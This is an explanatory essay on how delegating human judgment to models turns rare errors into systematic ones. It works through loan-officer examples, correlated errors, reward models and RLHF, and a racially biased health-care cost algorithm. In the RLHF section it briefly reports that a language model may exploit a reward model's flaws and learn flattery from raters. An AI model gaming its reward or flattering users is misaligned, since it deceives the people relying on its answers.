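# How one judgment error is repeated across millions of automated decisions

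## What does it mean to hand a judgment to a model?

Banks, employers, schools and public agencies use models to make decisions about people, or to advise the staff who make them. A model in this sense is a program that takes in facts about a case and returns a score or a verdict. Every such model depends on human judgments about what it should predict, which past cases it should learn from and what score is good enough. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also depend on human judgments, because developers train them partly on people's opinions about which of two answers is better. An *encoded judgment* is a judgment that a person or team has fixed in a rule, a choice of target, training labels, ratings or written principles, and that a model then applies.

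Handing a judgment to a model turns a decision into a policy, even if nobody writes the policy down. A loan officer who turns down one applicant has made a decision. If she is wrong, one person goes without a loan, and she reads the next application afresh. If she instead writes the rule "decline anyone who has held their job for less than a year" and the bank puts it into its software, she has made a policy. The software will decline every applicant who fits the rule, including people she would have approved had she met them.

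*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, rejects the usual comparison between a model and a person making up their mind. Institutions rarely leave hiring, credit or admissions to one person's discretion. They surround these decisions with formal rules, assigned roles and some way to object, and a model takes over the work of this whole system. Saying that human minds are opaque too is therefore a weak defence of an opaque model, since that opacity is largely why the system exists.

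### Error, bias and noise

Suppose five loan officers read the same file and estimate the chance that the applicant, a self-employed electrician, will default. Their estimates are 12%, 14%, 15%, 17% and 32%. Among many applicants like him, 10% default. An error is the gap between a judgment and the right answer, so all five officers are in error, by 2 to 22 percentage points.

All five also guessed too high. This is a *shared bias*, an error that most of the judges make in the same direction. Perhaps the bank's training course taught them to be too wary of the self-employed. Their guesses average 18%, and hiring more officers from the same course would not lower that average.

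Unlike the other officers, the fifth takes any gap in an applicant's address history as a sign of dishonesty, and this file has a gap. She is making an *idiosyncratic error*, a mistake that one judge or team makes and most other competent judges would not.

The five officers also gave five different answers to the same file. This is *noise*, unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, by different judges or by one judge at different times. If the fifth officer rereads the file on a Friday and writes 25%, the difference from that officer's first answer is also noise.

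Bias and noise can overlap. For the bank, the fifth officer's habit is part of the noise, because the electrician's chances depend on which officer gets his file. Within her own decisions, though, the habit is as consistent as a bias, because she will repeat it with every applicant who has such a gap. *How noisy is your company*, a strategy+business article on the book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes three kinds of noise. Level noise comes from judges who are harsher or milder overall. Pattern noise comes from judges who react differently to particular cases, as with the address habit. Occasion noise comes from one judge who varies from day to day, as with the Friday reading.

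In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview, Kahneman and Sibony define bias as the average error and noise as the variability of the errors. They measure noise with an audit that compares many people's independent judgments of the same case. At one investment firm, analysts who had the same company accounts and were supposed to apply the same methods produced valuations that differed by 44% on average between any two of them. The firm's leaders had not known the spread was so wide. The audit needs no right answer because it only compares the valuations with each other, so it cannot show whether the average valuation was accurate.

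### How a judgment gets into a model

The officers' judgments, or anyone else's, can enter a model by several routes.

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| A hand-written rule | A manager writes "reject applicants without a driving licence" and a programmer turns the line into code |
| The choice of what to predict | An employer decides that a good worker is one who is rarely late |
| The choice of training examples | A bank trains its model only on people to whom it has already lent money |
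| Labels | A school takes teachers' marks on old essays as the answers that a grading model must reproduce |
| Ratings of answers | A reader picks the longer of two chatbot answers as the better one |
| Written principles | A company writes "choose the less harmful answer" and an AI system applies the line to thousands of pairs |

Even hand-written rules, which seem the most transparent option, can hide the judgment of a second person, the programmer who turns the policy into code. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that when a policy is vague, the programmer may settle the doubtful points alone, and so make policy without any authority to do so.

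The choice of what to predict, called the target variable, is harder to recognise as a judgment. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) describe how practitioners must turn a vague goal, such as finding good employees, into a variable that a model can predict. Several variables will usually fit the goal, and they have different consequences. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of defining a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, that target puts them at a disadvantage even where they outperform their colleagues in everything else. This can happen even if nobody on the team holds any view about immigrants. A bank that wants a loan model also has to choose more than a target. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware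 ML Fairness* (2023) adds the inputs and the "prediction universe", which is the set of cases about which the model will make predictions.

A model's labels may record what people decided (essay marks) or what later happened (loan repayments). The difference matters because a model that predicts outcomes can in principle do better than the officers who approved the loans. Some labels are hard to classify. An arrest is recorded as a fact about the person arrested, but it also depends on a police officer's decision, and many crimes never lead to one. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan conclude that human judgment is unavoidable where no objective record of the target exists.

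### From labels to decisions

Supervised learning is the standard way to build a model from labelled cases. A developer collects, say, 10,000 past loans, describes each by a few numbers such as income, debts and missed payments, and attaches a label: 1 if the borrower defaulted, 0 if not. The model begins as a formula with adjustable weights. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, the formula adds up the weighted facts into a total *z* and converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

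σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

At the start the weights are arbitrary, so the scores are useless. The training program compares the scores with the labels, shifts each weight a little in the direction that brings the two closer, and repeats this until further changes no longer help. The developer then tests the formula on loans that were not used in training. Suppose the finished formula for *z* starts at −3 and adds 0.8 for every missed payment. For an applicant with two missed payments, *z* is −1.4 and the score is about 0.20, which the bank interprets as a 20% chance of default.

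Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, part of a course on machine learning, uses a spam filter to explain how a score becomes a decision. A message may score 0.75, but the filter can only move it to the spam folder or leave it alone, so someone has to choose a threshold above which a message counts as spam. Similarly, the bank would decline the applicant above with a threshold of 0.15 but lend with a threshold of 0.25. It can't tell from its loan records which threshold is right, because that depends on how many good customers it is willing to lose to avoid one bad loan. Even a model built from data therefore needs a final rule that someone writes by hand.

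The program can also be trained on the fifth officer's past decisions instead of the repayment labels. Nothing in the procedure separates right labels from wrong ones. If the files record gaps in address history, the program will adjust the weights until the formula marks applicants down for them, because that brings the scores closer to her decisions. The test on held-back files will not catch the mistake, since her decisions are the labels there too. The result is a *model of the judge*, meaning a model fitted to predict a judge's decisions rather than real outcomes. The effects of her Friday moods are unrelated to anything in the files, so the weights cannot reproduce them, and they mostly average out over enough cases.

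### From comparisons to a language model

A chatbot's answers have no repayment record. A language model first trains on a huge body of text, learning to predict the next word or part of a word. At this stage, it continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025), shows one such model completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model produced George W. Bush's name, then continued with unrelated scraps of web pages. Developers correct this by training the model further on well-written questions and answers. Its answers still lack much of what people want, and developers supply a large part of that through *raters*, which are people or AI systems that label data or pick the better of two answers.

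Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give two reasons to ask people for comparisons: qualities such as tone, politeness and safety seldom have one correct answer, and people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Comparison may also reduce noise. Sibony argues in McKinsey Quarterly that managers will agree more readily on which of two colleagues has the better relationship skills than on whether one of them deserves a "two" or a "four".

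Records of these choices make up *preference data*. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes each record as a prompt, two answers and a label for the one the rater preferred. Some early projects had raters mark the strength of their preference on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert the developers reduced this to a win or loss for training. The label also leaves out the rater's reason, and Movva and colleagues warn that developers lack a clear understanding of what such data encode.

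A *reward model* is a model trained on preference data to score answers. To build one, developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B)

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, and σ is the same function as in the loan example. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. If the rater picks A, training moves the scores slightly further apart, and if the rater picks B, it moves them the other way by almost three times as much. Adding the same amount to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself and serves only to rank answers. Liu and colleagues classify this as supervised learning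 with the preferences as labels. It has the same weakness as the loan example, because a careless or eccentric preference counts exactly as much as a sound one. The formula also gives each answer a single score, regardless of who rated it, so it treats disagreement between raters as random variation around a single true quality, which is a strong assumption about matters of taste.

*RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The language model writes several answers to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model to make the high-scoring answers more likely. No rater reads these new answers. Training maximises the average score minus a penalty that grows as the language model's output probabilities move away from their starting values. Liu and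 colleagues explain that the penalty is used because the reward model is imperfect, and that without it the language model may drift towards answers that exploit the reward model's flaws without being any better.

RLHF is now one of several training stages. In mathematics and other fields where software can check an answer, developers also train models on the result of the check. The raters are often AI systems. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles, and a language model picks whichever of two answers better fits one of them. Its picks then serve as preference data. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data are high in noise and low in bias, and AI feedback is the reverse. The claim about human data needs some caution, because Lambert also lists biases that human raters pass on to models, including a preference for long answers and flattery.

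### What delegation adds

An officer reads perhaps twenty files a day, while a model can score a million overnight. A reward model likewise applies its raters' preferences to answers none of them saw. People delegate judgments to models mainly for this speed and reach, but also for consistency, since the same file gets the same score on Friday as on Monday. Sibony says in McKinsey Quarterly that algorithms eliminate noise, but that those trained on biased human judgments may introduce a systematic bias, which he calls a very serious issue.

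Consistency is easy to mistake for correctness. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. Even if the coach applies this rule every season and so treats like cases alike, there is still no good reason for any of the choices.

Handing a judgment to a model removes the fresh look at each case. The people who build the model must decide in advance which facts will count, and applicants can supply only the facts the form asks for. An online loan application, for example, may give them no way to point out a mistake in their credit file, which they could do in person with a loan officer. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe an American system for allotting home care in which an assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems, because the person was an amputee. Almost anyone reading the case would have seen that this answer defeated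 the purpose of the question.

If the bank encodes the fifth officer's judgment, her Friday moods no longer affect its lending, but her suspicion of address gaps reaches every applicant who has one, with no colleague to read the file differently. Whether encoding a judgment removes an error or repeats it depends largely on the kind of error and on whether anyone can check the model's output against something other than the judgment that went into it.

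## How does a rare error become a systematic one?

Imagine a bank with a hundred loan officers. Each year a million people who would repay apply for loans, so refusing any of them is an error. They fall into a hundred types, with 10,000 people in each. Every officer judges 99 of the types correctly and refuses everyone of the remaining type, which is different for each officer. Officer 17, for example, refuses seasonal workers because he once lent money to one who never repaid it.

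The bank assigns applicants to officers at random, so each applicant has a 1% chance of getting the one officer who misjudges people like them. For a seasonal worker, that is officer 17. Over the year, the bank wrongly refuses about 10,000 people, roughly 100 of each type of applicant.

If all 10,000 of these people reapply, about 9,900 get their loans, because a second randomly chosen officer repeats the error only one time in a hundred. If the other 100 try a third time, about one person is still without a loan. This happens without anyone at the bank noticing the error.

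### Encoding officer 17

To make decisions faster, the bank trains a model on officer 17's past decisions. The choice seems harmless because he is as accurate as any of his colleagues. The model reproduces his judgment exactly, so it approves 990,000 applicants and refuses all 10,000 seasonal workers.

| | Hundred officers | Model of officer 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals at the first attempt | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
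| Still refused after a second attempt | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| Still refused after a third attempt | about 1 | about 10,000 |
| Risk to a seasonal worker | 1% | 100% |
| Risk to anyone else | 1% | 0% |

The bank makes as many errors as before, but they now all fall on seasonal workers, and the other 99 types of applicant are better off. Seasonal workers get the same refusal however often they reapply. If other banks use the same model or a closely related one, which is called algorithmic monoculture, those banks will refuse them too.

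The bank also loses its best evidence that officer 17 was wrong. While a hundred officers were deciding, about 9,900 seasonal workers a year got loans and repaid them, and anyone could have compared those records with his refusals. The model lends to no seasonal workers, so the bank gets no new repayment records that could show the model is wrong.

The errors are now easier to correct because all 10,000 have the same cause, and a single change to the model would end them. Before, the bank would have had to correct the different habits of a hundred officers. But someone has to notice the pattern first, and the figure most people would check doesn't show it.

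### Why overall accuracy does not change

The overall error rate is an average. For each type, multiply its share of applicants by the error rate for that type, then add up the results:

Hundred officers: 100 × (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.01

Model of officer 17: (0.01 × 1) + 99 × (0.01 × 0) = 0.01

Both systems are therefore 99% accurate. If the bank tests each one on 1,000 applicants who it knows would repay, it will find about ten errors. The model's errors will all involve seasonal workers, while the officers' will be spread across different types of applicants.

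An analyst who sorted the ten errors by occupation would spot the pattern immediately, but one with no reason to look at occupation might sort them by age or region and see nothing unusual. Errors affecting rarer types of applicant are even harder to detect. If seasonal workers made up one applicant in 10,000, a test of 1,000 people would have a 90% chance of including none.

### Training on all hundred officers

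The 10,000 errors disappear if the bank instead trains its model on everyone's decisions. Suppose it uses 100,000 past files, of which 1,000 come from seasonal workers. Officer 17 refused the ten or so he handled, and his colleagues approved the other 990. The model learns that an officer has about a 1% chance of refusing a seasonal worker. With a threshold of 50%, it approves them all. The same happens for every other type of applicant.

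Here the encoded judgment is better than any individual officer's. The data still contain all the officers' mistakes, but correct decisions outweigh each one 99 to 1. This works only if the officers make different errors and several of them have seen each type of applicant.

Without the first condition, following the majority can increase errors. Suppose that 60 of the 100 officers wrongly refuse people who have recently arrived from abroad, perhaps because they all learned to treat a short credit history as a bad one. If 10,000 of these newcomers apply and are randomly assigned to officers, the bank refuses about 6,000. The others get loans, and someone who keeps reapplying will probably reach one of the other 40 officers before long. A model trained on all the officers' decisions estimates a 60% chance that an officer would refuse a newcomer. Because that is above the threshold, the model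 refuses all 10,000, which raises the error rate on these cases from 60% to 100%.

Overall accuracy is misleading here because it improves. The officers made about 15,900 errors, 6,000 on newcomers and about 9,900 on the other 99 types, while the model makes 10,000. A bank that looked only at the total would conclude that its model had cut errors by more than a third.

The tipping point is 50% only because the bank set the threshold there. If the bank refused every applicant for whom the model predicted more than a 30% chance of refusal, 31 officers with the same blind spot would be enough to get every newcomer refused.

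Something similar happens when developers prepare data to train language software. Several annotators often label the same item, and developers usually keep only the majority's answer. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) compared individual annotators with the majority using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. For labels marking disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3, so the majority's answer was a poor guide to what about a third of them thought.

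*Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) examined this effect in models trained on two datasets of posts labelled for sexism. Majority labels represented opinion well when the sexism was clear. In other cases they tended to leave out the minority's view, and the models trained on them represented it even less. The same concern applies to labels for harmful content. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) identified samples that particular demographic groups considered harmful but the majority did not. Using only majority labels would leave those groups' objections out of a model's training data.

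The bank can in principle discover from repayment records that newcomers repay, but no comparable record shows whether a post is sexist. Nor are people mistaken merely because others outnumber them. These results therefore support the claim that majority labels turn a split opinion into a nearly uniform one, but they do not establish that the majority was wrong.

### When one officer labels all the rare cases

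Pooling also fails if only one officer has seen a type of case. Suppose all seasonal workers apply at a mountain branch where officer 17 works alone. Even if the bank trains its model on decisions from all hundred officers, every label for a seasonal worker will be his. The model will learn to judge those applicants as he does, and the other officers' decisions contain nothing that would correct any mistakes he makes.

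How the bank assigns the files matters more here than how rare the type is. If the bank had only three files from seasonal workers and assigned them at random, the chance of officer 17 getting at least two would be about 3 in 10,000. Even a few labels give good protection if they come from different people.

Organisations often send unusual cases to a specialist. This is usually sensible because the specialist knows the most about them, but it also means that the cases labelled by only one person are likely to be the ones colleagues would find hardest to check.

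The damage depends on what the files record. If nothing in them distinguishes seasonal workers from other people with similar incomes and debts, the model can't learn to single them out, and officer 17's refusals will be a few labels among many approvals. If the files do record seasonal work, the model may also mark down other people with irregular jobs, such as actors, whom he would have approved.

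### How many independent judgments are there?

Real judges share some of their errors but not all. Statisticians describe this overlap with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if the judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together.

Suppose that *n* officers estimate the same applicant's chance of default and the bank averages their estimates. Each officer's error has a variance *v*, which measures how widely it scatters, and each pair of officers has the same correlation *r*. The variance of the summed errors has two parts. The officers' own variances contribute *nv*, and the overlaps between them contribute *n*(*n* − 1)*rv*. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

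(*v*/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *m* fully independent officers, the variance would be *v*/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent judgments:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If *r* is 0.1, a seemingly mild overlap, 1,000 judgments are equivalent to 1,000/100.9, or about 10, independent ones. The first 100 are equivalent to 9.2, so the next 900 add less than one. The effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, however many judges the bank hires.

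When AI models act as judges, they can share so many errors that a panel is barely more accurate than its best member. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven developers to decide how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the first implies the second, and counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, there would have been fewer than one such item. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

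More accurate AI judges can be less independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested AI judges on picking the better of two answers. Ten judges built from five small models had an error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were far more accurate, averaging about 92%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. The experiment does not identify the cause of the higher correlation.

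Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. At the bank, if 49 officers misjudge newcomers, on top of their individual blind spots, the average correlation between all the officers' errors is about 0.11, and a majority vote judges every applicant correctly. If 51 officers misjudge them, the correlation rises only to about 0.12, but a majority vote refuses all 10,000 newcomers. Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors were concentrated in a smaller group of judges, the measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

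### How widely can the total vary?

In the original example, the hundred officers together made about 10,000 errors, and so did the model of officer 17. The model's total is much less predictable from year to year.

Suppose a new ski resort opens and 50,000 of next year's million applicants are seasonal workers. Under random assignment, every applicant still runs a 1% risk of error, so the bank still makes about 10,000 errors. The model of officer 17 makes 50,000, because it misjudges every seasonal worker, and its total depends entirely on how many of them apply. In RLHF, training itself can shift the mix of cases in this way, because it steers the language model towards answers that the reward model overrates.

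The officers' total varies only by luck, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of √(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 100, so in 95% of years it will be between roughly 9,800 and 10,200. At the other extreme is a model with a 1% chance of containing a programming slip that makes it refuse everyone. Its expected number of errors is also 10,000 (1% of a million), but the bank will see either none or a million.

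When errors are partly correlated, the variance of the total number of errors is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be if they were independent. *n* is the number of decisions, here one million, and *r* is the correlation between errors on different applicants, estimated before anyone knows which mistakes the model contains.

| Correlation between errors | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
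|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | about 100 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | about 3,100 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | about 31,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | about 100,000 |

A correlation of 0.001 between errors would be almost impossible to detect in a few hundred cases, yet over a million decisions it makes the spread in the yearly total about thirty times as wide. The bank could staff a complaints office for 10,000 errors a year, give or take 200. Planning would be much harder if the total might be almost nothing or several times the average.

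### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known documented case of one design choice affecting decisions on this scale comes from American hospitals. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial tool for finding patients who need extra help with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital in the study, patients who scored in the top 3% automatically qualified for a programme that offered dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

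The developers needed a target that stood for "needs extra care", and they chose the patient's total medical costs in the following year. Sick people generally cost more to treat, and insurance claims record costs precisely. The tool did not use race as an input.

The score predicted cost well but was a poor measure of need. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost was bound to understate how ill Black patients were. To explain the lower spending, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and time off work, and to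 worse relations between Black patients and their doctors.

The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of automatically qualifying patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

To isolate the effect of the choice of target, the researchers also trained three new models in the same way on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The models differed much less on conventional measures of accuracy. For instance, the highest-risk patients accounted for 16.5%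 of all costs under the total-cost model and 12.1% under the chronic-conditions model. Someone comparing the models on such measures could have considered any of them acceptable.

Doctors could have corrected the scores, since they could see patients' records and made many of the enrolment decisions, but they corrected very little. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Picking patients at random from among those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the ones with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

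Unlike officer 17's error, this bias was shared, which makes it closer to that of the 60 officers who misjudged newcomers. Predicting cost was standard across the industry, and the Society of Actuaries had used it as the measure of accuracy when it compared ten widely used tools. A hospital that switched suppliers might well have bought a tool with the same bias. The study does not show that doctors working without a tool would have chosen more fairly.

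When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. Together they then tried a new target that combined health with cost and left the rest of the system alone. This cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores as White patients by 84%, from 48,772 to 7,758, so the original choice of target had caused most of the problem.

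New York's financial and health regulators wrote that same month to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum developed the tool, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. They told the company to stop using the tool or produce evidence against the study, and said the results were unlawful whether or not anyone had intended them. UnitedHealth replied that the study had confirmed how well the model predicted cost, and that the score was only one element alongside the doctor's expertise. The first point is true but doesn't answer the criticism, and the enrolment figures weaken the second. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, objected that the study looked at how a single medical centre used the tool. Her objection is fair for the findings about doctors, but it applies less to the scores themselves, because the manufacturer found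 the same gap in its national data.

Researchers at the University of Chicago set up an initiative in November 2019 to help health systems examine their algorithms. According to UChicago News in *New UChicago initiative aims to improve health care algorithms for underrepresented groups*, the same kind of mistake kept turning up: when an algorithm went wrong, it was often predicting its target accurately, but the target was a poor one.

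In a letter about a 2024 rule, HHS, the US health department, said that hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify the risk of discrimination in patient-care tools whose inputs measure traits such as race, sex or age. The tool in the 2019 study used age and sex but not race, and its racial gap came from its target, so a check that begins with the list of inputs could easily miss the gap. In July 2026, however, HHS ended liability for unintended unequal effects under its rules for Title VI, the federal law against racial discrimination in programmes that receive public money. The department will still consider statistical disparities, but only as evidence of intentional discrimination. A gap like the one in the 2019 study, which Obermeyer and colleagues describe as inadvertent, would no longer break those rules on its own.

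## Is a model of a judge better or worse than the judge?

Since the 1960s, psychologists have repeatedly found that a simple model of a judge, fitted only to the judge's own decisions, predicts real outcomes slightly better than the judge does. They call this technique judgmental bootstrapping. These findings suggest that encoding one person's judgment may be less reckless than the case of Officer 17 makes it look.

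*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested whether a model of a judge is better or worse than the judge, using the records of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics. About half had been diagnosed with psychosis and the rest with neurosis. All had taken the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that produces 11 scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists used only these scores to rate every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

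For each psychologist, Goldberg built a linear formula, a weighted sum of the scores. He chose the weights that made the formula's results best match that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then calculated how strongly the ratings and the formulas' results each correlated with the diagnoses.

| | Psychologists | Models of psychologists |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
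| Average | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| All 29 ratings averaged | 0.35 | 0.33 |

In 86% of cases the model was more accurate than the psychologist it came from. Even when Goldberg built the models on a tenth of the patients and tested them on the others, the models were more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. The gain was small, though, and at one of the seven sites the average psychologist was clearly more accurate than the average model (0.20 against 0.13).

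Goldberg's explanation is that the formula leaves out occasion noise, such as the effect of boredom or tiredness on a psychologist's ratings. Averaging all 29 ratings removes this noise too, along with many of the psychologists' individual quirks, which is probably why the average did better than the typical model. But averaging requires all 29 psychologists to judge every patient.

### What the model removes and what it keeps

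An equation from 1964, the lens model equation, separates a judge's inconsistency from the judge's other failings. Suppose a loan officer estimates how likely applicants are to repay, using the facts on a form. The officer's accuracy is the correlation between those estimates and what the applicants later do:

accuracy = *G* × *R*_e × *R*_s + *C* × √(1 − *R*_e²) × √(1 − *R*_s²)

The values below are averages from *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a working paper that combined 259 judgment tasks from five decades of research. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks.

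| Term | What it measures | Average |
|---|---|---|
| *R*_e | How well the best linear formula predicts repayment from the form | 0.79 |
| *R*_s | How well a linear formula predicts the officer's own estimates | 0.80 |
| *G* | How closely the predictions of those two formulas agree | 0.81 |
| *C* | How far the officer is right about things that both formulas miss | 0.05 |

With these values, the officer's accuracy is 0.81 × 0.79 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.61 × 0.60, or about 0.53. A model of the officer applies the officer's weights consistently, so *R*_s is 1 and the second term is 0. The model's accuracy is 0.81 × 0.79, or about 0.64.

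The best linear formula would reach 0.79, so the officer falls short by 0.26. The model recovers 0.11 of that by being consistent. The other 0.15 comes from giving the facts the wrong weights, and the model recovers none of it because it uses the same weights.

Suppose the officer's weights are much worse and *G* is only 0.40. The officer's accuracy falls to 0.27 and the model's to 0.32, so the model is still better, though both are poor. But if *G* is −0.30, meaning that the officer mostly favours the wrong people, the officer scores −0.17 and the model −0.24. The model does worse because it removes the officer's lapses, which had reduced the effect of the bad weights.

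The officer can also beat the model by knowing something the form leaves out, or by noticing that two facts matter only in combination. With the average values above, *C* would have to exceed about 0.35 for this advantage to outweigh the officer's inconsistency. The equation can't fully separate this advantage from inconsistency, because a low *R*_s may reflect a complicated but consistent rule as well as random variation.

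Experts come closer to beating their models than novices do. Putting Karelaia and Hogarth's averages into the equation gives 0.54 for the judge and 0.67 for the model among novices, and 0.48 and 0.50 among experts. The experts worked on less predictable tasks, which is one reason they do not score higher than novices, but their *C* was much higher (0.17 against 0.03). Karelaia and Hogarth found that models have the largest advantage when outcomes are predictable and judges are inconsistent, inexperienced and given the facts rather than having to find them.

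The averages probably make the models look somewhat better than they are. Most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, many with artificial sets of facts. Where an experiment did not report *C*, Karelaia and Hogarth usually assumed it was zero. They also note that a proper test needs new cases, whereas their figures for the models come from the equation. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* adds that earlier reviews failed to correct properly for measurement error and other flaws in study design.

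Still, the basic result has held up in many settings. *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (Camerer, 1981) concluded that replacing judges with their models would improve judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001), a review of the research, cites three studies in which the technique improved companies' production decisions.

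### Are the judge's weights worth copying?

A model may beat the judge because it captures the judge's expertise without the lapses, or because almost any consistent formula would. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared the two explanations using graduate admissions at the University of Oregon's psychology department. The task was to use students' test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college to predict how staff would later rate them.

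The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, and a model of the committee reached 0.25. Formulas that weighted the facts randomly, but each in the right direction, averaged 0.39, and weighting all the facts equally produced 0.48. The committee's figure is imprecise because it is based on only 23 students. An earlier paper on the same admissions, *A case study of graduate admissions*, found that the committee did worse than two of the standard measures did when used alone, and concluded that trying to judge other qualities had made the committee less accurate.

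Across the five tasks that Dawes compared, random weights did better than models of the judges on three, and equal weights did better on all five. These results weaken the claim that the models capture refined expertise. They also show that wrong weights often do little damage. Suppose two unrelated facts, *X* and *Y*, are on the same scale and the ideal score is *X* + 2*Y*. A judge who uses 2*X* + *Y* reverses their importance, yet the two scores correlate at 0.80. If the judge instead thinks *Y* counts against people and uses *X* − 2*Y*, the correlation is −0.60.

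Dawes concluded that experts are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. In one study he cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated overall severity. The severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the recorded features did.

Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers looked at financial ratios for 60 firms and judged which half would go bankrupt within three years. The officers were right 74% of the time on average, and models of them were right 72% of the time. Goldberg later rescaled some lopsided ratios and found that 72% of the models then beat the officers they came from. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, more than either the officers or the models did.

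All these comparisons use average accuracy, which can hide an error like officer 17's that affects only a small group.

### How inconsistent are experts?

The case for encoding gets stronger as judges get more inconsistent. In Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman describes an audit at a company that insured financial firms against fraud. The company wrote realistic, routine cases, and about 50 underwriters each priced them. The measure of noise was the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' prices, divided by the average of the two prices.

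strategy+business gives the median difference as 55% for underwriters and 43% for claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 senior executives how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%. A difference of 55% means, for example, that one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another $16,700. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem* points out that such errors do not cancel out, because the low price may lose the company money and the high one may lose it the customer.

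*Noise* bases its case for reducing this variation on a statistical equation in which average squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared. For the five loan officers who judged the electrician's risk of default, the average squared error is 115.6, of which 64 comes from bias and 51.6 from noise. If all five had given their average estimate of 18%, they would still have been wrong, because the right answer was 10%, but the average squared error would have fallen to 64.

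The bank could also remove the noise by encoding the fifth officer's estimate of 32%, but the squared error would then be 484, about four times what it was before. The equation shows the benefit of removing noise only when the bias stays the same, and encoding one person's judgment can change the bias greatly. The insurance audit has a similar limit as evidence for models of judges. It measured differences between underwriters, which a model of one underwriter would remove by applying that person's prices to everyone.

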